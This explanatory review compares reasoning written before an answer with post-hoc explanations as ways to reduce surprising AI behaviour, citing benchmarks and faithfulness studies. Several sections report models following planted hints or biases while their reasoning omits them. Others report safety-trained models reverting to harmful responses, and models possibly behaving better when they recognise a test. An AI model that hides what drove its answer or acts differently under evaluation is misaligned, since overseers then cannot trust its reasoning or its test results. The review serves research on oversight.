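# Whether showing a model's reasoning before its output reduces surprising behaviour compared with post-hoc explanations

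## What the question asks and how surprise can be measured

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Most leading models now write out some working before they answer a question or take an action, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model can also explain an answer after giving it, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Developers and researchers have hoped that one or the other would make surprising behaviour less of a problem. Surprising behaviour means an output or action that an informed user did not expect, whether or not it was a mistake.

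Whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer can affect the answer as well as the reader. Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), expresses the two orders as probabilities. Let *x* be the request, *y* the answer and *z* the explanation, and read the vertical bar as "given". A system that predicts and then explains draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). A system that explains and then predicts draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Only in the second order can the explanation affect the answer, because the whole explanation is part of the input from which the model computes the answer. Reasoning traces follow this order.

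A reasoning trace is not necessarily a reliable account of the answer. Researchers introduced step-by-step reasoning mainly to improve performance on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, as Sun recounts, and the text that people can inspect was a by-product. A trace can also leave out what influenced the model, which is the subject of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

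Post-hoc explanation is the older practice. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), two widely used methods, each fit a simple model around one prediction of a complicated one. LIME alters the input many times, for instance by deleting words, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the complicated model near that input. SHAP tries the words in many combinations and calculates each word's average effect, so that the effects add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. For a spam filter, either method might show that "winner" made a message more likely to be classed as spam and "invoice" made it less likely.

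A chatbot's post-hoc explanation is usually a paragraph of prose, and it may come from a different model than the one that answered. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 answered exam problems and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations. A confession is a narrower kind of post-hoc account, in which a model is asked after answering to report whether it followed its instructions.

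### What products show in late 2026

Most commercial products show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, instead of the raw trace or a new post-hoc explanation. They often show it only if the user asks.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. A different model writes a summary of it, and on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default. Developers who leave it off receive an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their program passes back on later turns so that the model can continue its reasoning. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer may lead to a refusal.

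OpenAI has much the same arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra and its other reasoning models: developers never get the raw text, and they get a summary only on request. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down element that users can open or ignore. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers using the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models can get only summaries of the "raw thoughts", and Google's instructions for app builders say these are also off by default. The builder of each app then decides whether its users see the summary.

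The Chinese developer DeepSeek sends the chain of thought alongside the answer, and reasoning is on by default, according to its *Thinking Mode*. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) can also read its chain of thought. This is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, although OpenAI advises developers in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* to give end users a summary.

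The amount of reasoning a product shows can change without much notice. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained in a forum thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, that the summaries had shrunk to headings. One user gave the same counterfeit-coin puzzle to the same model through Codex and through OpenAI's paid developer service. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the developer service returned whole paragraphs. This is a single user's test, but it suggests that two people using the same model may see quite different amounts of reasoning.

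The companies' reasons for withholding traces have little to do with surprise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) calls the trace "protected reasoning" and warns that outsiders who extract it can use it to reproduce the model's abilities, a practice known as distillation. By November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) was presenting the protection of exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, argues that hiding the lengthy thoughts makes the Gemini app cleaner, and adds that very few of its users read them anyway.

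### Writing reasoning and showing it

Kilpatrick's remark matters because people often confuse a model writing its reasoning before it answers with a person seeing that reasoning before the answer. With Claude Fable 5.2, the first happens without the second by default, since developers cannot turn its reasoning off but receive none of the text. If its answers under this default are steadier than those of a model that answers straight away, writing the reasoning may be the cause, but showing it cannot be, because it was not shown.

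To measure the effect of writing a reasoning trace, an experimenter can let the model reason in one condition but not in the other, and compare the outputs without showing anyone the trace. To measure the effect of showing the trace, the experimenter can keep the outputs fixed and vary what people see alongside them. An experiment that compares a reasoning model whose trace is visible with an ordinary model that has no trace changes both factors at once, so its result would be hard to interpret.

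The word "before" is also ambiguous. A trace precedes the answer in the model's output, but a reader may see it at the same time as the answer, or weeks later, when an engineer checks the logs to find out what went wrong. Fernandes and colleagues used two timings in one study of logic problems. One group read the full trace before clicking a button to reveal the final answer, while another received a summary together with the answer. Palod and colleagues always showed the answer alongside the trace, summary or post-hoc explanation, so their study compares kinds of text but doesn't test the effect of timing.

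Post-hoc explanations sometimes arrive early enough to prevent a mishap. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, drafts an email to a client, explains the draft, and waits for approval before sending it. The reviewer can stop the email whether the model wrote its reasons before or after settling on the draft, although the order may greatly affect whether those reasons are true.

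### Four meanings of "less surprise"

Suppose an office gives its AI assistant 1,000 requests, and 50 of them end in a way an informed user would not have expected. The supplier then changes how the assistant explains itself and announces that the assistant has become less surprising. This claim could mean four things.

The model might produce fewer unexpected outputs. For example, the count might fall from 50 to 40, or from 5 per cent of requests to 4 per cent. This would benefit everyone, including people who never read the reasoning.

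Or a reader might predict the outputs better. The model still produces the same 50 oddities, but a careful reader of its explanations now foresees 20 of them. That leaves 30 surprises for this reader and 50 for a colleague who skips the explanations.

Alternatively, a person or a monitor might stop 10 of the 50 outputs before they take effect. A monitor is a second model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or both and flags misbehaviour. Forty outputs still get through, the same number as when the model itself improved, but the office now depends on its checker. If the checker is switched off or overloaded, all 50 get through.

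Last, users might only feel less surprised. Suppose the model still produces 50 unexpected outputs and nobody foresees or stops any of them, but the average rating on a seven-point surprise scale drops from 6 to 4 because each odd result now comes with a sensible-sounding reason. This could be worse than no change, because users who find every outcome natural have less reason to check.

Measures of how often readers foresee or stop oddities also need to include false alarms. A reader who expects trouble from every request will foresee all 50 oddities but be wrong about the other 950 requests. If a reader flags 100 requests to catch 20 oddities, 80 of the warnings are false, and people in a busy office may soon ignore all of them.

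Overall accuracy can hide how many surprises an explanation helps a reader foresee. If a model gives the usual result on 950 of 1,000 requests, a reader who always expects that result is right 95 per cent of the time. If an explanation helps the reader foresee 20 of the 50 exceptions, with no false alarms, accuracy rises to 97 per cent. The simulatability gain is prediction accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it, though some researchers rescale it to allow for how easy the prediction was to begin with. Here the gain is only two percentage points, even though the reader has foreseen two fifths of the surprises.

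Reasoning that a model writes before its output could in principle improve any of these four measures. A post-hoc explanation cannot reduce the number of unexpected outputs among the answers it accompanies, because those answers already exist. It could reduce unexpected outputs only indirectly, for example if developers learned from the explanations and retrained the model. But it could still help a reader predict the next answer, or help someone stop an action that has not yet gone ahead. Writing the reasoning first therefore has a built-in advantage if the measure is the model's own behaviour, but experiments are needed to show whether it reduces unexpected outputs in practice.

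### Why error is a poor guide to surprise

Surprise and error overlap only partly. An agent asked to speed up a slow web page may find the fault in the database and repair it there. The repair is correct, but the person who asked may be astonished that the agent altered the database. A translation program that always renders a certain idiom word for word is wrong each time, but its regular users expect the mistake. Making a system more accurate could even make it more surprising for a while, if its users had grown used to its faults.

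Surprise depends on what a particular person expects. To measure it directly, researchers would have to ask people what they expect, then show them the output and compare the two. Most studies measure something easier, such as how often people accept wrong answers, how much they trust the system, or how well they predict its answers.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. It differs from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing the explanation seems to a human reader. Sun warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. No one can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers must test faithfulness indirectly, and their tests sometimes give conflicting results.

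Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict what the model would do on an altered input. Suppose a model declines to suggest a sleeping pill and explains that the user is 16. A reader would infer that it would suggest one to a user of 40. The experimenter changes the age and runs the model again, and if it still declines, the explanation has misled the reader. The input has to change because a trace often contains the answer to the original question, which a reader could "predict" by copying it. Of the common measures, this one is the closest to measuring surprise, but it covers only how well readers predict the model's behaviour, not what the model does or whether anyone stops it.

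Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Two similar measures of it can give different numbers. The false acceptance rate is the share of a system's wrong answers that people judge to be right. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of the answers people judged right that were in fact wrong. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong and a user accepts 60, including 20 of the wrong ones, the false acceptance rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, and false trust is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. A user who accepts all 100 answers has a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent but false trust of 50 per cent.

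Neither figure measures surprise as it happens. Someone who accepts a wrong answer notices nothing odd at the time and is surprised later, when a total doesn't add up or a client complains. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret. A user may trust a system more because its behaviour has become easier to predict or because it now writes well, and a questionnaire that asks only about trust can't distinguish between these reasons.

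## Explaining first or answering first: what changes in the model's output

Multiplying the two steps of each order gives the probability of a particular explanation and answer. With *x*, *y* and *z* again standing for the request, the answer and the explanation, a model that explains first produces the pair with probability

*p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

and a model that answers first produces the same pair with probability

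*p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*).

A mathematician might object that these must be equal, since both are standard ways of splitting up one joint probability. They would be equal if the model held a single consistent set of probabilities for every pair of explanation and answer, but nothing in its design ensures this. It does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so the probability it gives to an answer straight after the question can differ a good deal from the probability it reaches by explaining first. The second figure is an average over all the explanations it might write:

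Σ*z* *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

### One question worked both ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

A model that answers first must do any subtraction and addition inside the network, between reading the question and writing the first digit. In the illustration, the model gives 27, which is wrong. If the user then asks for an explanation, the model continues from a text that already contains 27. It may invent sums that lead to 27, or it may do the sums correctly, reach 9 and contradict itself. Either way, the user has already received the wrong answer.

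A model that explains first writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9, so it only has to copy the 9 when it gives its answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sums are right in 90 per cent of the traces, and that the model answers 9 in 99 per cent of cases when they are right and 10 per cent when they are wrong. It then answers 9 with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 90 per cent. If it would answer 9 only 40 per cent of the time when answering straight away, writing out the sums first removes most of the errors.

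Writing the reasoning first also introduces a new source of error. If the model writes 23 − 20 = 13, that slip becomes part of its input, and when the next step is to add 6, it will probably answer 19 instead of 9. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers because their traces diverged early. Wei and colleagues mention later work in which taking the most common answer from many runs improved results, which could not happen if every run gave the same answer.

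Some evidence fits this account, at least for arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used a probe, a small program that estimates a value from a model's internal state. On multi-step sums, the probe could predict the answer only after the reasoning had begun, and its accuracy for each intermediate value rose a few tokens before that value appeared in the text.

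A model that explains first can still give an answer that doesn't depend on its explanation, because it still has the request *x* as input when it answers. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes a stricter design by Camburu and colleagues, in which one model writes an explanation and a separate model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. The second model computes *p*(*y* | *z*), so the request can affect the answer only through the explanation, which isn't true of ordinary reasoning traces. This design reduced accuracy only slightly on one set of sentence-comparison problems, but the paper also cites a study in which explaining first reduced accuracy considerably on a data set with more possible answers.

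### Moving the reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues tested directly whether order matters. They gave the model a few solved problems to imitate (eight for arithmetic) and varied only the format of the solutions, which showed the answer alone, the reasoning followed by the answer, or the answer followed by the reasoning. The percentages of correct answers below are for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

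| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Reasoning after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Simpler arithmetic problems (MAWPS) | 43.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 |

Reasoning placed after the answer barely improved accuracy. This counts against the idea that worked solutions help merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, since the model saw the same solutions in both orders. Wei and colleagues also had the model write a row of dots before answering, equal in length to the equation needed to solve the problem. The model then scored 6.4 per cent on the school maths problems, about the same as with no reasoning, so extra length alone did not explain the gain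 from reasoning first either.

The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse with it. The 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, for example, solved 3.2 per cent of the school maths problems without reasoning and 1.6 per cent with it. Large models gained little on one-step problems, and the accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, fell from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent on the easiest set.

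These models are long obsolete, but an undated personal blog post, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, repeats the test with two models from 2025. GPT-4.1 solved 48.8 per cent of the school maths problems when it had to answer before reasoning and 94.9 per cent when it reasoned first. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 64.0 and 96.1 per cent. The post gives conflicting numbers for its version of the dots test, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but the gaps are very large and in the same direction as LaMDA's.

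The post also shows that comparisons of models with and without reasoning can be misleading, because a model may write out its reasoning even when the prompt leaves it out. GPT-4.1 still scored 94.8 per cent when the solved examples showed only answers, apparently because it wrote out the steps anyway. This is harder to notice in current products. If a user asks Claude Fable 5.2 for an answer followed by a justification, the model will already have reasoned out of sight, so the response is not really answer-first. The justification is still post-hoc, and it may give different grounds from those in the hidden trace.

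### Questions about a text

Arithmetic is close to an ideal case for reasoning first, because its steps are separate and each depends on the last. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared explaining first with answering first on three sets of questions about short texts. An artificial set listed who knew whom and what jobs people had, then asked questions such as who spends time with a student. HotpotQA used encyclopedia-style passages with misleading ones mixed in. e-SNLI asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each set had 250 test questions, and the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

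| Model | Order | Artificial passages | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Explaining first | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| | Answering first | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | Explaining first | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
| | Answering first | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | Explaining first | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| | Answering first | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Explaining first | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
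| | Answering first | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

With text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models, explaining first scored five or six points higher than answering first in every comparison. Those margins are about as large as the variation Ye and Durrett saw when they swapped one set of solved examples for another, so they are suggestive at best. For the other three models, the better order varied by task. InstructGPT did nearly 18 points worse on e-SNLI when it explained first. Ye and Durrett point out that the big gains from reasoning in earlier work came from tasks that resemble running a program, which their tasks do not.

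They also checked whether each explanation supported its answer. On the artificial passages, InstructGPT's answer followed from its explanation in 95.2 per cent of cases when it answered first, but in only 64.8 per cent when it explained first. For text-davinci-002 the figures were 96.4 and 85.2 per cent. Someone who read text-davinci-002's explanation before seeing its answer would have been surprised by the answer about one time in seven. Answering first can hardly produce this kind of surprise, because the reader already knows the answer and the model only has to write an explanation that fits it. On HotpotQA, however, InstructGPT's answers matched its explanations more often when it explained first.

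An explanation given after the answer can be a better warning of a wrong answer than one given before it. On the artificial passages, Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was consistent with the facts in the passage and whether each answer was right. For InstructGPT, the two checks agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases when the model answered first and 66.5 per cent when it explained first. Ye and Durrett then trained a small program to correct the model's confidence using signs that an explanation was unreliable, which improved accuracy on all three datasets. A post-hoc explanation can therefore improve the answer a user receives if it is checked before the answer is sent.

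### Does explaining first make the explanation more faithful?

An explanation can accurately describe where an answer came from without having helped to produce it. The expectation that reasoning written first will be more accurate combines two ideas that *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation correctly reports what decided the answer, and a post-hoc explanation can have that too. For example, a driver who brakes by reflex and afterwards says that a child ran out may be giving an accurate explanation that had no part in the braking.

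To measure how faithful an explanation is, they inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and ran the model again. If the word changed the model's prediction a lot, a faithful explanation should mention it, and if the word made no difference, the explanation should usually leave it out. Their score is the correlation between how much the prediction changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that mentions carry no information. A score that only counted how often explanations mention the important words would give full marks to a model that repeated the whole question every time.

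The largest model in the 2024 study, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.41 on e-SNLI when it answered first and 0.30 when it explained first. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, it scored 0.08 answering first and 0.04 explaining first, both too low to be of much use. When the task was to spot which of two sentences was absurd, it scored higher explaining first (0.24) than answering first (0.17). Explaining first lowered its accuracy on e-SNLI from 85.5 to 74.9 per cent.

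*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a much larger follow-up by the same group, tested 75 models from 13 families on the same three kinds of question, with 20,000 word insertions for each. In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the question was whether it followed that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that the text left this open. When the word "greyish" was added before "building", it assigned 93.8 per cent to the answer that he must be outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, with no mention of the new word.

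Explaining first typically did not improve accuracy in these models, and it did not improve faithfulness either. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the two results may be connected, perhaps because the models could answer these questions without reasoning in advance, so their answers did not depend on the explanation even when it came first. That fits the results on arithmetic, where models clearly did need the steps. They did not test this interpretation, however, and their method has limits. It inserts one word at a time and looks for that word in the explanation, so it misses paraphrases. In addition, a sensible human reason is usually the correct reason for the questions they used, and the models were not the kind that developers now train to produce long reasoning traces.

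Models that explained first also tended to be more confident in their answers, because the explanation had already pointed to one of them. The uncertainty had moved from the answer, *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), to the choice of explanation, *p*(*z* | *x*). A model that looks certain at the end of its trace may therefore write a different trace next time and be equally certain of a different answer.

### Training models to reason about rules

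What users expect from an assistant depends partly on the rules it is meant to follow. Deliberative alignment, a method proposed by Guan and colleagues, trains a model to reason about written rules before it responds. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the method in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Researchers collect harmful and harmless requests and label each with a category. They give a capable reasoning model each request together with the rules for its category, and it writes a reasoning trace and a response. The researchers then delete the rules from the record and use a scoring model to remove poor responses. Finally, they train a model to produce the trace and response from the request alone, often followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The trained model is supposed to recall and apply the relevant rule without being shown it.

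*STAR-1* (2025) sets out such rules as policies for eight categories, each with an objective and instructions for how to respond. A request for a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details, for example, falls under privacy and personal data. The training changes *p*(*z* | *x*) by making traces that apply the rules more likely, in the hope that these traces lead to better responses.

A model that reasons before it answers can still respond inconsistently to the same request. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on traces from a range of larger ones and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that got an unsafe response on a single try got safe ones in more than half of the eight samples. The unsafe responses still contained reasoning, so a user who sent one of these requests twice could see reasoning both times but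 get a refusal first and then the harmful material.

The unsafe responses also resembled what the model would have produced before its safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this by comparing the internal states of the versions before and after safety training on the same text. When they sampled eight responses and kept the one least like the earlier version, harmful requests succeeded 28 to 35 per cent less often on average across three test sets. Scores fell by about 8 per cent on maths and about 11 per cent on general knowledge. When they instead kept the response in which the model was most confident, harmful requests succeeded 46 to 87 per cent more often.

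These comparisons cover different ways of choosing among reasoned responses, so they do not show how much the reasoning itself contributed. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. But the comparisons do show that a model trained to reason about rules can retain its old behaviour and revert to it at random, which is close to the definition of surprising behaviour. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use. This problem affects tests of conduct generally, including the 2025 stress test of deliberative alignment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates models for deception.

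### When reasoning first makes the output worse

Gajjar and Shah (2026) report an extreme case in *CRAFT*. They wanted small models to sort mobile-network traffic into four types and give reasons that an engineer could check. They trained Qwen 3.5 2B (about two billion parameters) on examples containing only measurements and the correct label. The model reached 77 per cent accuracy when asked for just a label. When asked to reason first, its accuracy fell to zero, and none of its outputs contained a readable answer. In the failed output they print, the model repeats its formatting instructions until it reaches its length limit.

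Rewarding the model for a correct format, some reasoning and a correct label did not help, because it never produced an output that met all three criteria. Giving it reasoning traces to imitate worked. A larger model saw each example with its correct label and wrote reasoning to justify the label. A second copy of the larger model then tried to recover the label from the measurements and the reasoning, and Gajjar and Shah kept only the examples where it succeeded. The best models trained on these examples scored 86.5 and 94.6 per cent on two data sets, on a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms, and every output was readable.

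The training traces in this remedy are themselves post-hoc explanations, written by a model that knew the answer, and the small model learns to write similar text before it answers. The check on the traces is also weaker than it looks, because the second copy could see the measurements as well as the reasoning and might have found the label without the reasoning. A trace that only named the label would probably have passed too.

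Reasoning can also make a model more sensitive to details that its users would think trivial. In the coin-tracking test, LaMDA scored 49 per cent without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 99.6 per cent when given solved examples written by one of the paper's authors, but 71.4 per cent when another author worded the steps for the same problems differently. Someone who relied on the near-perfect version would have had no reason to expect the drop.

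### Gains that need no reader

Wei and colleagues, and Ye and Durrett, measured accuracy by comparing the model's answers with a key. Any gain from reasoning first therefore came from the model writing the reasoning, not from anyone reading it, so a product that hides the reasoning keeps the full benefit. According to the blog's figures, GPT-4.1 gets about 51 in 100 school maths problems wrong when it answers first and about 5 when it reasons first. A user who expects correct answers will be surprised far less often when the model reasons first.

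Whatever deliberative alignment achieves also requires no human reader, because the rules influence the trace and the trace influences the response. Even choosing the safest of eight responses doesn't require one, because a program does it by comparing internal states.

A faithful explanation helps only someone who reads it. Reasoning first typically made answers no more accurate on short common-sense questions, so any benefit there would have to come from someone reading the explanation. But explanations written first were no more faithful on those questions than explanations written afterwards, so that reader would have had little reason to insist on getting them first.

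## Whether reasoning written first shows what decided the answer

A reasoning trace written before the answer can influence it, but does not have to. The model may be almost certain to give a particular answer as soon as it has processed the question, and then write reasoning that leads there. Many readers still treat the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) counts 16 of 42 papers on medical AI, and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems, that present traces as a way to interpret a model.

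### Planting a hint

The best-known test gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions with no hint. Young then picked a random wrong option for each question and asked again with a hint pointing to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint only when the model switched to that option, because the hint had presumably caused the switch.

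The mention rate is the share of switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of those traces acknowledge it, the rate is 40 per cent, and the other 70 questions don't count. A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model gets right without the hint and asking open questions, where a chance match with the hinted answer is unlikely.

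When a hint influences a model's answer but the reasoning trace doesn't mention it, the trace is a poor guide to how the model will answer without the hint. Suppose a nurse adds "I think it's B" to a question, and the model answers B with a trace that lists only medical reasons. A colleague who reads the trace will expect B when she asks the same question without the remark, but the model may answer C.

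Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they added biases to prompts, for instance by giving solved examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

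Young found higher rates with the same six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint, and a separate program searched the traces and the final answers for hint-related words such as "professor" or "grader". The table gives percentages for eight of the models.

| Model | Trace acknowledges the hint (judge) | Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the final answer |
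|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace but never in its final answer. Young takes such gaps as a sign that models suppress mention of the hint. But the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so a short answer would naturally leave the hint out.

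The rate also depended on the hint. Traces acknowledged the hint in 79.4 per cent of switches when the prompt claimed that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, and in 35.5 per cent when the prompt said that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1's mention rate of 74.8 per cent is nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference, and the choice of judge may explain more of it. In *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gave the same R1 traces to two judges. The older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its figure was close to that of Chen and colleagues. Nobody has the correct labels needed to tell which judge is right. Mention rates are therefore more useful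 for comparing models within one study than as absolute figures.

### Newer models and unplanted biases

The test works only if models follow hints, and Anthropic stated in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) that recent Claude models no longer did so often enough. Redwood Research repeated the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that every one still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the older models that Chen and colleagues tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still switched to a wrong option on 24 per cent of the eligible questions when a black square appeared beside it, after the square had marked the answer in ten earlier examples.

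The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, Redwood Research saw only OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of hints that appeared in the raw traces.

In all 30 models, traces acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second try without a hint. After Redwood Research removed the questions where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. This is somewhat reassuring for users who mainly worry about wrong answers, because traces are more likely to acknowledge the hints that could mislead the model. It is less useful for predicting the model's behaviour, since unacknowledged correct hints also change its answers.

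Commercial models can follow hints without mentioning them, including on questions with higher stakes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, Claude followed a wrong hint 80 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 74 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, and the other two almost never did.

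Written reasoning can leave out a bias even when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Each argument looks fine alone, so a reader would have to see both to notice that a bias towards "yes" may have decided the answers.

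### Cutting and corrupting the trace

A hint test can show that a trace left something out, but not whether the rest of the trace affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had the model answer with none of the trace, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the answer never changes, the reasoning made no difference to it.

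The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. One problem stated that 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in that reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The written steps clearly affected that answer.

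The answers could depend on the trace even where reasoning barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting the trace short changed more answers than on any other set except algebra. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could answer many of these questions confidently without reasoning.

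A model that ignores a corrupted trace may be doing the right thing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that a capable model given a flawed trace must either give the correct answer it would have given anyway or follow the flawed steps to a wrong one. Most users would prefer the correct answer, even though the trace did not produce it.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning begins

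Cox and colleagues looked for signs of the answer inside the model just before it started to reason. They used five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's internal state at the final colon. This state is a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions.

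For each model and task, the researchers took 500 training questions and averaged the model's states separately for the questions it went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives a direction, *w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no). For a new question, they measured how closely the model's state pointed along *w*, and a high score predicted a yes.

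They measured the quality of these predictions by AUC, or area under the curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer yes has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it will answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The AUC was above 0.98 in every model for anachronisms and social judgements. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Logic was also the task where reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. At least some of those answers were therefore probably decided during the reasoning.

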